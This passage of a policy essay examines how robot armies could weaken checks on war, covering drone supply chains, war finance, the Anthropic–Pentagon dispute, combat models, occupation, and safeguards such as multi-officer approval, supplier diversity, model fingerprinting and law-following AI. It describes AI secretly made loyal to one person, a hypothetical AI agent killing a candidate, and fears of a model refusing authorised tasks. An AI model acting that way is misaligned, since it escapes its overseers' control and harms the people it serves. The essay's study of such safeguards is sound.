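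The effect of stocks is easy to calculate:

- days until shortage = stock ÷ (daily use − daily deliveries from other suppliers)

Suppose an army uses 10,000 drone motors a day and has 600,000 in stock. If the supplier of 80% of them stops deliveries, the army must draw 8,000 a day from its stock, which then lasts 75 days. If the other suppliers double their output, the stock lasts 100 days. An attacker chooses when to start the war and can stockpile first, so a supplier has little power over a short war of aggression and more over a long one.

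### Who could cut off the drones

Drones depend on several supply chains, and the people who control them are seldom workers on a picket line.

| Input | Who could withhold it | When the force would notice | Ways round a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors, magnets and batteries | Mostly Chinese firms, and China's government through export licences | When stocks run out | Stockpiles, new factories, buying through third countries |
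| Chips | A few designers and manufacturers, and governments that license exports | When stocks run out | Smuggling, less powerful chips |
| Satellite links | The operator, or a government with authority over it | At once | Other satellites, radio relays, fibre-optic cable |
| AI models | The developer | At the next version, if the military already has its own copy | Another developer, freely available models |

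China makes about nine in ten of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into the motors of small drones. In April 2025 its government began to require licences for exporting some rare earths and the magnets that contain them. It announced much wider controls in October, then suspended them for a year after a deal with the United States. President Zelensky complained in May 2025 that Ukraine could no longer buy Mavic drones from China but Russia could. Skydio, an American drone manufacturer, had to ration batteries to one per drone after China sanctioned it in October 2024.

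Ukraine and the United States have both tried to depend less on foreign drone parts. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 small drones that it said contained only Ukrainian-made components. But a manufacturer can assemble a motor at home and still import the magnets inside it. In December 2025 the American communications regulator stopped approving new foreign-made drones and key drone parts, but within weeks it exempted some of them until 2027.

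With drones, then, the Chinese government holds much of the power coal miners once had. Miners bargained with their own rulers and could demand rights for their fellow citizens. A Chinese official who refuses an export licence is carrying out China's foreign policy, and might cut off a country defending itself while supplying the aggressor. The Chinese workers who make the parts cannot legally form independent unions.

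Chip makers often have even less control, because their products pass through many hands. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia processor in Russia's V2U attack drone, despite American export controls. Satellite operators are the closest modern equivalent to the miners in one respect, because nobody can stockpile a connection. Ukraine learned this when someone limited its use of Starshield in October 2026. But only a few people need to agree to such a limit, and the engineers who impose it may not know why.

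### Wars on credit

Robots can save a leader from answering for deaths, but someone still has to pay for the machines. In *Taxing Wars* (2018), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a war tax gives citizens a reason to ask whether a war is worth its price, and that borrowing removes this reason. The United States paid for much of the Second World War and most of the Korean War with taxes. It cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, as it went to war in Afghanistan and Iraq, and borrowed to pay for those wars. Kreps thinks the borrowing helped them continue for years with little public scrutiny.

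Survey experiments by Kreps and Gustavo Flores-Macías support part of this argument. Americans and Britons were less willing to support a war funded by taxes than one funded by government borrowing.

Paying for a $200 billion-a-year war through taxes would cost each of 150 million taxpayers about $1,330 a year. If the government borrowed the money at 4% interest instead, the interest on the first year's borrowing would cost each taxpayer only about $53 the next year. After ten years of borrowing, including borrowing to pay the interest, the annual interest would be about $640 each, still less than half the tax, but taxpayers would also owe the original $2 trillion.

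War taxes do not reliably stop wars. Americans paid very high taxes during the Second World War and still supported it because they thought it was necessary. A government that borrows to fight also depends on its lenders, who can demand higher interest or refuse to lend. But lenders care mainly about repayment, so a war of conquest that looked profitable might not worry them.

### States that live on oil or machines

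A government that earns its money from oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers. This is the central idea of rentier state theory, which political scientists developed to explain why many oil-rich countries in the Middle East were not democracies. Michael Ross compared many countries in 2001 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following individual countries over long periods and finding that growing resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Some of the oil-rich countries in a comparison like Ross's may have been undemocratic before anyone found oil there.

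Jeff Colgan found that oil-producing states started military disputes unusually often when a revolutionary leader governed them, as in Libya under Gaddafi, but not otherwise. This suggests that oil gives ambitious leaders more freedom to act but does not make every leader ambitious.

Russia shows how a long war can use up this freedom. Oil and gas supplied about 30% of federal revenue in 2024 but less than a quarter in 2025, when prices fell. In January 2026 the government raised value added tax from 20% to 22%, and the finance ministry said the money would go mainly to defence and security. Putin therefore had to make ordinary Russians pay more. They had little power to refuse, because shops collect the tax on nearly everything people buy and voters had no competitive election in which to object.

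A state that owned highly automated factories and mines might resemble an oil state, with a large income and little need for its people's work. Ben Garfinkel's argument about automation and democracy implies something similar. But an oil state depends on foreign buyers, and factories that produce consumer goods also need customers with money. The ruler would depend least on others if machines could make weapons directly from domestic materials, but no country has machines that can do this today.

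### Google and Project Maven

Software engineers have already tried to withhold their work from the military. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to recognise objects in drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to leave the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and then promised not to develop AI for weapons.

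The employees changed Google's policy but not the government's. Other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into the system that American forces used in their campaign against Iran. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. Engineers with rare skills can be expensive to lose, but they have little power over the state if another company will do the work.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

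The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The terms under which the department used Claude had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two.

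In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei accepts that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. He objects to fully autonomous weapons for the same reasons he has given elsewhere, that current AI is unreliable and that machines without proper oversight lack the judgment of professional troops.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who could rule these uses out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

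Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that if it didn't, he might label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first measure treats a supplier as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

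Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the department had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though she said the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law did not require a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach"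 at a hearing in May (*Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Bloomberg Government).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The legal analyst Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought that the court would probably agree to it. For now, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the appeals court's ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

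Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms excluded battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. He described broader restrictions than the two in Amodei's statement and in the California court's account of the negotiations.

### How much the refusal could stop

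Anthropic had less control over the military's use of Claude than the word "veto" suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the two restrictions were only contract terms. Once the department had a copy of the model, Anthropic could not see how the department used it, change it or switch it off. Michael objected that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission before making an exception during an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

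The appeals court's majority focused on an earlier stage, when the company trains the model and can make it more likely to refuse some requests. A developer's main power over a military customer is therefore to withhold or shape the next version. That power could matter greatly if the next version were much better than anything the government already had.

The government still had access to AI after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. Anthropic says that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. A drone manufacturer that sold only to the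 army could hardly afford to refuse it.

If all the leading AI companies had kept the same two restrictions, the government would have had to compel one of them, build its own system or accept the restrictions. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that they wanted a common position. But each company can gain a contract by accepting terms that another has refused, just as a port can gain cargo that its neighbour has turned away.

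### Whether a company should have this power

The main objection to relying on AI companies as a check on war is that nobody elected them. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

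A company that can stop a president from misusing a robot army might also stop a president from defending the country, and its shareholders' interests differ from the public's. If one chief executive could disable the army, the danger of one person controlling it would only have moved from the government to a company.

Dockers and munitions workers had no mandate from voters either. They could withhold their own work, but they could not command the army, and the government could still look for other workers. Anthropic was in a similar position in February 2026, since other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon and Amodei had offered to help it change supplier. The lack of a mandate would be a stronger objection to a company with no competitors, or to one that secretly built its own restrictions into a weapon. It is also a stronger objection to companies than to unions, because a few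 executives can decide for a whole company, whereas thousands of dockers had to agree before a port stopped.

Companies can restrain a government only if it lets them refuse its demands. Anthropic was able to sue the American government and win one of its two cases. A Chinese company that refused the Chinese army would have no comparable protection, so limits set by AI developers would restrain democracies more than the dictatorships they may have to fight.

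## Sustaining a war of conquest when both sides have robots

A leader who no longer needs willing soldiers or patient voters still has to defeat an enemy, who may have robots too. After a victory, the robot army would have to control the people in the territory it had taken.

### Gartzke's theory of automated war

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, starts from the bargaining model of war and asks what the two sides learn by fighting. They learn who is stronger, and they learn about each other's resolve, meaning how much each will sacrifice to get its way. Gartzke reasons from there in five steps:

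1. Robots make fighting cheaper, above all in a country's own lives, so governments use force more often and over smaller matters.
2. A government that risks only machines shows little resolve. Its enemy can reasonably hope that it will give up once people start to die.
3. Battles between machines therefore settle less. The side that loses its robots can build more, or simply refuse to concede, and the conflict drags on.
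4. Whoever wants to end the conflict has to destroy something the other side values more than machines. With few soldiers in reach, that means civilians, leaders and factories.
5. Robots could patrol conquered land more cheaply than soldiers, so territory could become worth taking again.

If only one side has robots, the other cannot win by killing soldiers, so it must give in or attack elsewhere, for example through terrorism in its enemy's cities. If both sides have robots, the side that loses the robot battle still decides whether to accept defeat. Gartzke's example is the 1991 Gulf War, when more than five weeks of bombing did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait, and ground troops had to drive his army out.

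That example concerns coercion, which works only if the other side agrees to do something. Gartzke distinguishes coercion from conquest, which needs no agreement. Once an aggressor's robots have destroyed all of the defender's, they can seize land without waiting for a surrender. The defender could then build new robots, find allies or resist the occupation, but the aggressor would hold the land in the meantime. Gartzke's claim that robot battles decide little is therefore weaker for wars of conquest than for wars over a government's policies.

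Gartzke's views on how often states would fight are also less settled than the first step suggests. He writes elsewhere in the article that robots would mainly change where states fight, because a side that expects to lose will concede before the fighting starts. In his lecture slides, *Democracy and Robots*, he calls the net effect of one-sided automation uncertain.

He acknowledges that no war without human combatants has ever taken place, so most of the theory is deduction.

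| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Cheaper fighting leads to more frequent use of force | American drone strikes in Pakistan and experiments with officers; nothing on invasions |
| Risking machines shows little resolve | Deduction; Zegart's survey of foreign officers points the other way |
| Battles between machines settle less | Deduction |
| Attacks move to civilians and factories | Deduction, with a partial parallel in the Second World War |
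| Cheap occupation makes conquest attractive | Deduction, drawing on Gartzke's earlier research into the end of colonial empires |

The Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War supports Gartzke's point that a technology meant to save soldiers can end up killing civilians. Britain and the United States built heavy bombers partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches, and planned to hit military targets precisely. When their crews could not do so, both countries turned to mass bombing that killed enormous numbers of civilians. But millions of enemy soldiers were in the field at the time, so the Allies did not bomb cities for lack of human targets there.

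### What twice the numbers are worth

If deaths no longer limit a war, the number of machines matters more. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of this during the First World War, which MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains. Red has R machines, and each destroys r enemy machines per hour. Green has G machines, and each destroys g. Then:

- red's losses per hour = g × G
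- green's losses per hour = r × R

It follows that r × R² − g × G² stays the same throughout the battle. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its machines' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number, so the model is called the square law.

If 2,000 red machines fight 1,000 equally good green ones until one side has none left, √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732, red machines survive, which is 87% of the red force. Green's machines would have to be four times as effective as red's to make the fight even. If they were three times as effective, red would still win and keep half its force. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more machines to destroy.

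The square law holds only if every machine on each side can see and fire at the enemy, and commanders try to prevent that. MacKay gives an example in which the green machines are three times as effective and fight the two halves of the red force one after the other. Green wins with 58% of its machines left. The law also fails when machines fire into an area without seeing their targets, as artillery often does. Strength then rises only in proportion to numbers, and a force half the size needs machines only twice as effective to match its enemy. The law also fails, at least early in a battle, when a few very capable machines face many poor ones, because the capable machines always have a target close by while the larger force cannot make full use of its numbers.

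Real battles fit the model badly. MacKay reports that researchers had only partial success fitting it to the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) adds that researchers have also applied such models to the war in Ukraine, and that simulations of particular battles tend to diverge from what happened.

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues tested the idea on simulated drone swarms in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026). One swarm flew at a target, such as a ship or a base, and another tried to intercept the attackers. Numbers again mattered more than rate of fire, though slightly less than under the square law. A swarm outnumbered two to one had to fire about 3.2 times as fast to compensate, rather than four times.

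The attackers had an advantage in this simulation because they flew around the defenders instead of fighting them head-on. With 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers destroyed every defender and then the target. By the researchers' formula, a defender with equally good weapons needs about 65% more drones than the attacker. A defender whose weapons have too short a range is as badly off as if the attacking swarm were 10 to 100 times larger. Clark and colleagues did not test this on real drones, and their result depends on the flight rules they chose.

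### Industry as the limit

In a long war, each side replaces its losses. Suppose country A builds 2,000 robots a month and country B builds 1,000 of the same quality, and they fight every month until one side has none left. Under the square law, A has about 1,732 left after the first month. It starts the second with 3,732 and ends it with about 3,595, while B starts every month with 1,000. B would do better to hide its robots and save them up, but it still cannot catch up if A saves too.

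A rich aggressor with human soldiers might have to stop fighting a poor defender. American industry in the 1960s was vastly larger than North Vietnam's, but the United States still left Vietnam, partly because Americans would not accept more deaths. A robot army would remove that reason for stopping, so the aggressor could keep fighting for as long as it had the factories, suppliers and lenders to support the war.

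A country can have more drones than an enemy with a larger economy. Ukraine's economy is about a tenth the size of Russia's, but by their governments' own accounts Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024 while Russian forces received about 1.5 million. Ukraine managed this because small drones are cheap, because it put a large share of its resources into them and because allies paid for much of the rest of its war. The European Union's economy is several times larger than Russia's. If its wealthy allies keep paying, a defender in a war fought with machines may have more industry behind it than the attacker.

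### Orwell's rule about weapons

In October 1945, soon after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, George Orwell argued in a newspaper column, *You and the Atom Bomb*, that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He allowed for exceptions. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and the atomic bomb seemed to be one too. He called rifles and hand grenades democratic weapons. Rifles were cheap and easy to smuggle, so even poor countries could get them and fight for their independence.

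A cheap drone that can destroy a tank seems to play the role Orwell gave the rifle, since it helps a country that cannot afford many tanks more than one that can. Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones could strengthen Taiwan against China by wearing down an invading force and disrupting its supplies. They say this depends on conditions including cheap procurement and factories that can keep producing under attack. Taiwan would have to meet these conditions while facing China, which makes most of the world's small drones.

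A single drone is cheap, but an army uses thousands a day. Orwell thought that only a way of fighting that did not depend on "huge concentrations of industrial plant" could reverse the trend towards fewer and stronger states. Drones depend on large industrial plants for their magnets, batteries and chips. A village could hide a rifle for twenty years and still use it, but a drone may be useless within months because software and jamming change so fast.

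Orwell also wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and rebel groups in Myanmar lost their advantage once the government had an answer. From October 2023, the rebels used modified commercial drones to bomb army outposts, many of which they captured. The military government then bought large numbers of drones and jammers, mostly Chinese, and in 2025 it retook several towns. Chinese pressure on some of the rebels to stop fighting also contributed. But the rebels lost their lead in drones within about two years, and the government had more money to spend on further weapons.

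### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) suggest that when both sides add weapons at the same rate, an invasion becomes easier at first and then harder.

In the model, a defender must guard several points along a front without knowing which the attacker will choose. The defender therefore spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. An attacker loses more than it destroys because defenders fight from cover. Only a limited number of units can usefully fight in one place.

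The next table applies the model to a front with ten points, each with room for 1,000 machines. The attacker loses two machines for every defending machine it destroys, and both sides always have forces of equal size.

| Machines on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
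| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

When both sides have few forces, the attacker can break through where the defender's front is thinly held. As both sides add forces, the defender can eventually close these gaps and fill the whole front. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Normandy landings of 1944, when German forces had to spread out along the coast because they did not know where the Allies would land. With many more troops on both sides, Germany could have held every likely beach.

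With missiles, by contrast, growth on both sides helps the attacker unless the defender can intercept every missile, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible. If the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time, 20 out of 100 missiles get through, and 200 out of 1,000.

They call it "plausible but far from certain" that drone swarms will eventually favour defence. Drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a defender might fill the air around a target with them, which it could not do with missiles. No army had used a large armed swarm when they wrote in 2019, and they treated the case as speculative.

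### Azerbaijan and Ethiopia

Azerbaijan's 2020 war is the best case for the view that drones help attackers. Its forces flew old, unpiloted biplanes over Armenian positions, and the air defences revealed their locations by firing at them. Turkish drones and Israeli drones that explode on their targets then destroyed the launchers, and later guns, tanks and reserves on the roads. Azerbaijan regained the districts around Nagorno-Karabakh and about a third of the region itself.

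Azerbaijan's drones very likely shortened its war with Armenia. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) quotes some of the strong conclusions that others drew. One called the drones a "magic bullet", and a German defence institute thought that Germany's own forces "would have hardly stood a chance" against such an opponent. But Armenia could hardly shoot back, with mostly Soviet-era air defences and few armed drones, and Azerbaijan spent more than three times as much on its military. The decisive battle was for the hilltop town of Shusha, which Azerbaijani infantry reached on foot through forests and ravines, partly in fog that kept drones away. Because the two sides were so unequal, the case is weak evidence about a war in which both have robots. Azerbaijan was also retaking land that other countries recognised as its own.

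In Ethiopia, drones helped a government that was close to losing. Forces from the northern region of Tigray had driven the federal army out of the region in June 2021, and by November they were within about 200 kilometres of the capital, Addis Ababa. The government used Turkish, Iranian and Chinese-made drones to attack vehicles on the few exposed roads that carried the Tigrayans' supplies, and in December the Tigrayans retreated to their own region.

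Drones probably saved Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed's government, but they did not win the war for it. Fighting continued until a peace agreement in November 2022, with a pause earlier that year. A drone strike in January 2022 killed more than 50 people at a camp for displaced families. Estimates of total deaths run into the hundreds of thousands, many from hunger and disease. The government still needed large numbers of people, so it called on citizens to take up arms, recruited tens of thousands of them and relied on troops from neighbouring Eritrea. Drones seem to have prolonged the war by keeping the government from defeat, although a Tigrayan march on the capital might have started another war.

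### Ukraine since 2022

The war in Ukraine is the only one of the three in which both sides have had very large numbers of drones. There were few in the spring of 2022, when Russian columns advanced deep into Ukraine along thinly defended roads. That September, Ukraine retook thousands of square kilometres around Kharkiv in less than two weeks because Russia had too few troops there. Both armies then dug in, laid mines and acquired many more drones. In 2024 and 2025 Russia took roughly 4,000 to 6,000 square kilometres a year, less than 1% of Ukraine each year, and at that pace it would need about a century to take the rest.

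This course of events resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of invasion, in which breakthroughs are easy at low density and rare at high density. Drones were not the only cause, since Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023 failed largely because of minefields and artillery, before small attack drones had reached their later numbers. Since then, drones have covered the front so thickly that neither side can gather tanks or troops for a large attack without the other seeing and striking them.

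Ukraine gained first, because drones stopped attacks that its short-handed infantry could not have stopped alone. Russia gained too, because drones make it very hard for Ukraine to take back what Russia holds. Operation Vivaldi in 2026 suggests that an attacker with ground robots can still advance where drones are sparse, though not far. Drones can also help an attacker by cutting off the defender's supplies. In early 2025 Russia used drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, to make the main road into Ukraine's foothold in Russia's Kursk region nearly impassable. Ukraine lost most of the foothold in March.

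On balance, drones have probably prolonged the war, since each side has used them mainly to avoid defeat. The two armies were still fighting in late 2026. An aggressor may accept a long war if its public tolerates one, and Russia's government has accepted very slow gains. But Russia has also lost an enormous number of soldiers, so the war does not show how long a leader would keep attacking if he were losing only machines.

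The attacks on cities support part of Gartzke's theory. In September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys in a single night. The United Nations counted more than 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025, the most since 2022. Both countries also used long-range drones against each other's industry. Russia mainly attacked power stations, and Ukraine mainly attacked oil refineries. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile example, even a defender who stops most drones will see more get through as the number launched grows. Producing more drones can therefore help the defender at the front and the attacker elsewhere. But Gartzke expected such attacks to come after soldiers had left the battlefield, and in Ukraine hundreds of thousands of soldiers were still on it.

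### How many people an occupation needs

After winning the battle, a conqueror has to hold the land. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, gave military planners their best-known rule for how many troops this takes. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), he studied 13 historical cases and concluded that success took 20 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 200,000 troops for a country of ten million. By Quinlivan's figure, Iraq in 2003 required 500,000 foreign troops. The United States and its allies never had half that number there, and an insurgency followed.

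The rule has long been used, but the evidence for it is mixed. The research centre IDA examined 41 conflicts and confirmed 20 per 1,000 inhabitants as a minimum. But the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) reports that the Center for Army Analysis, whose database IDA had used, put the minimum at 2.8, with more troops needed as violence rises. For a population of ten million, the two minimums would be 200,000 and 28,000. The U.S. Army counts local soldiers and police as well as foreign troops, and cautions that any such ratio depends on the situation.

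Some empires ruled with very few soldiers because local people helped them. Around 1900, Britain held India, which had nearly 300 million people, with an army of about 220,000, or fewer than one soldier per 1,000 people. Two-thirds of those soldiers were Indian, and Indian officials, landowners and princes did much of the governing. The number of troops an occupier needs therefore depends heavily on how many people cooperate. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* similarly finds that foreign armies needed fewer troops when they tried to win people over than when they relied on coercion.

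### Which of their tasks machines could do

Gartzke thinks the cost of soldiers helped to end colonial rule and that robots could bring on a "second colonial era". In a 2020 talk summarised in NSI's *Blood and Robots* (2020), he said that armies good at modern war tend to be bad at occupation. Bombers and submarines cannot control a crowd, but ground robots might, and Gartzke notes that Israel already uses remotely controlled vehicles to patrol its borders. However, an occupier has to govern people, which takes more than the noticing and stopping that a border patrol mainly does.

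No robot force has occupied a country, so the table is a judgement based on what machines can do elsewhere.

| Task | What machines could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching streets and borders | Most of it | Check alarms, repair equipment |
| Guarding bridges, depots and pipelines | Much of it, with remote operators | Respond to attacks, repair damage |
| Running checkpoints | Compare faces and documents with a database | Search vehicles, correct mistakes |
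| Searching houses and making arrests | Scout ahead | Nearly all of it |
| Finding resistance networks | Track phones, movements and messages | Recruit informers, question suspects |
| Running courts, schools and water supplies | Some of the paperwork | Nearly all of it |

Suppose that half of a 200,000-strong occupation force watches, patrols and guards, and that robots let one person do the work of five. Those jobs would then take 20,000 people instead of 100,000, and the whole force would shrink to 120,000. Even if the robots needed no people, the occupier would still need 100,000 for the other jobs. To cut the force much further, it would need machines that can search a house and arrest the right person, and Ukraine's ground robots cannot yet clear a building.

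China's control of Xinjiang, home to the Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, suggests that surveillance technology may increase the demand for police. From 2016 the authorities installed cameras across the region, checked people's phones and used databases to flag people as suspicious. They also advertised roughly 90,000 security jobs in about a year, because they needed officers to staff the new police posts and question the people who were flagged. Better software might later reduce the number of officers needed.

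The resistance could also have robots. An occupier's officials, police and local helpers have to live among the population, and a cheap drone can kill them at home or in their cars. Gartzke's theory implies that resistance fighters would attack these people rather than patrol robots. Without local helpers, the occupier would need more people of its own, so cheap drones could make occupation more expensive even if robots did most of the patrolling.

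Gartzke also explains that rich countries stopped seizing land because they can usually buy what they want for less than it costs to take it. Cheap robots would change that calculation most for mines, oil fields or a strategic strait, where the conqueror needs few of the inhabitants.

An aggressor can avoid most of the work of occupation by driving the inhabitants out. After a nine-month blockade, Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in a one-day offensive in September 2023. More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the entire population, fled within about a week, leaving Azerbaijan almost nobody to police. In Ukraine, Russian drone pilots have hunted civilians in and around the city of Kherson, and a United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that the attacks were meant to make people leave. A conqueror willing to do this is left guarding empty land, and robots can come much closer to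 doing that than to governing a city.

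## Rules that could take the place of the lost checks

Even in an army without soldiers, somebody would have to decide to attack a neighbouring country or fire on a crowd. Laws, contracts and the design of the machines could limit who makes that decision and specify who can stop it.

| Proposal | Check it would replace | Who could enforce it | How a leader might remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve orders | Refusal by soldiers and officers | Legislature, courts, the officers themselves | Appoint loyal officers, declare an emergency |
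| Several suppliers | Divided loyalties in a human army | Legislature, through purchasing law | Buy from one firm in a hurry |
| Machines that refuse unlawful orders | Refusal by soldiers and officers | Independent testers, whoever controls updates | Change the software or the official reading of the law |
| War-powers law that counts force used | Public anger over deaths | Legislature, occasionally courts | Veto, or deny that the law applies |
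| Budget limits | Soldiers' need for pay, taxpayers' resistance | Legislature | Use machines already in stock |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Soldiers' judgement about targets | Other states | Stay out or withdraw |
| Restored draft | Reluctance of conscripts and families | Legislature | Send machines and volunteers first |

Most of these rules need a legislature or court that the leader does not already control, so they would protect working democracies far better than dictatorships.

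### Splitting command of the machines

Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and describes two ways to arrange this. The first keeps the existing hierarchy, with each junior officer commanding a small group of machines, so that a general can use a large force only through these officers. The second lets the machines act as one large group but requires several people to approve their orders. Bigger changes to the machines' objectives would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

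Suppose 1,500 machines would be enough for a coup. Under the first arrangement, a force of 100,000 would need at least 67 separate commanders. The leader would again depend on officers who could refuse, though far fewer than in a human army. The software would also have to reject any order that bypassed the commanders.

Requiring several approvals may conflict with an army's need for reliable obedience, depending on the rule. In the next table, each officer decides independently, approving an illegal order 20% of the time and failing to approve a lawful one 10% of the time, through error or absence. These numbers are invented.

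| Approvals needed | Illegal order goes through | Lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One officer's | 20% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 6% | 1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five officers is safer and more reliable than trusting one, unless the leader fills the group with loyalists. If each of the five would approve an illegal order 80% of the time, the order would go through 94% of the time, compared with 80% for one such officer. The choice of officers therefore matters more than their number. Approvals also take time, so commanders would need standing permission to shoot down incoming missiles.

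Forethought also wants the military to buy from several independent suppliers, in case one of them has secretly made its machines loyal to somebody. The suppliers must use AI from different developers, or one developer could subvert every supplier's products. This protects against a treacherous supplier, but not against a president whom all the machines obey. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI working properly. Whoever held the switch could disarm the country, so it would need its own safeguards.

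The Pentagon has been centralizing the management of its uncrewed systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for them. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by 2 December the department had set deadlines for working out the details, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A single command can still divide authority among many officers, and a single manager can still buy from many firms. Rules requiring this would be easier to write now than after the command has established its routines.

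Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It argues that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. That is a reasonable argument for safeguards against an opportunist, but a leader who had planned a coup for years could start by replacing the people whose approval is required.

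### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that the law require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse illegal orders. They define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, which would include flying military drones and sending orders to soldiers. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, Herbosch, Latsonas and colleagues include in their definition of law-following AI a ban on using illegal means to carry out a lawful order.

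The proposal copies American soldiers' existing duty to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Ghiotto (2025) argues that the military should be the final check on a president who orders a coup or the killing of a rival, because immunity for the president does not make the order lawful. The soldiers who carried it out could still go to prison. An article in Lawfare quotes the law professor Jack Goldsmith calling the threat of prison "a very powerful check" and points out that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent.

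O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who is losing an election and secretly orders military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. To prevent this, the government would test agents before use and reject any that did not reliably follow the law. Congress could declare official acts by untested agents void, and other government systems could refuse to work with them. Declaring an act void can cancel an unlawful tax demand but cannot undo a shooting, so keeping armed robots within the law would depend mainly on the tests.

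Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each AI model after training and storing copies in several places, so that inspectors could detect whether a leader had replaced the software after the tests. The inspectors would still need the power to act on what they found.

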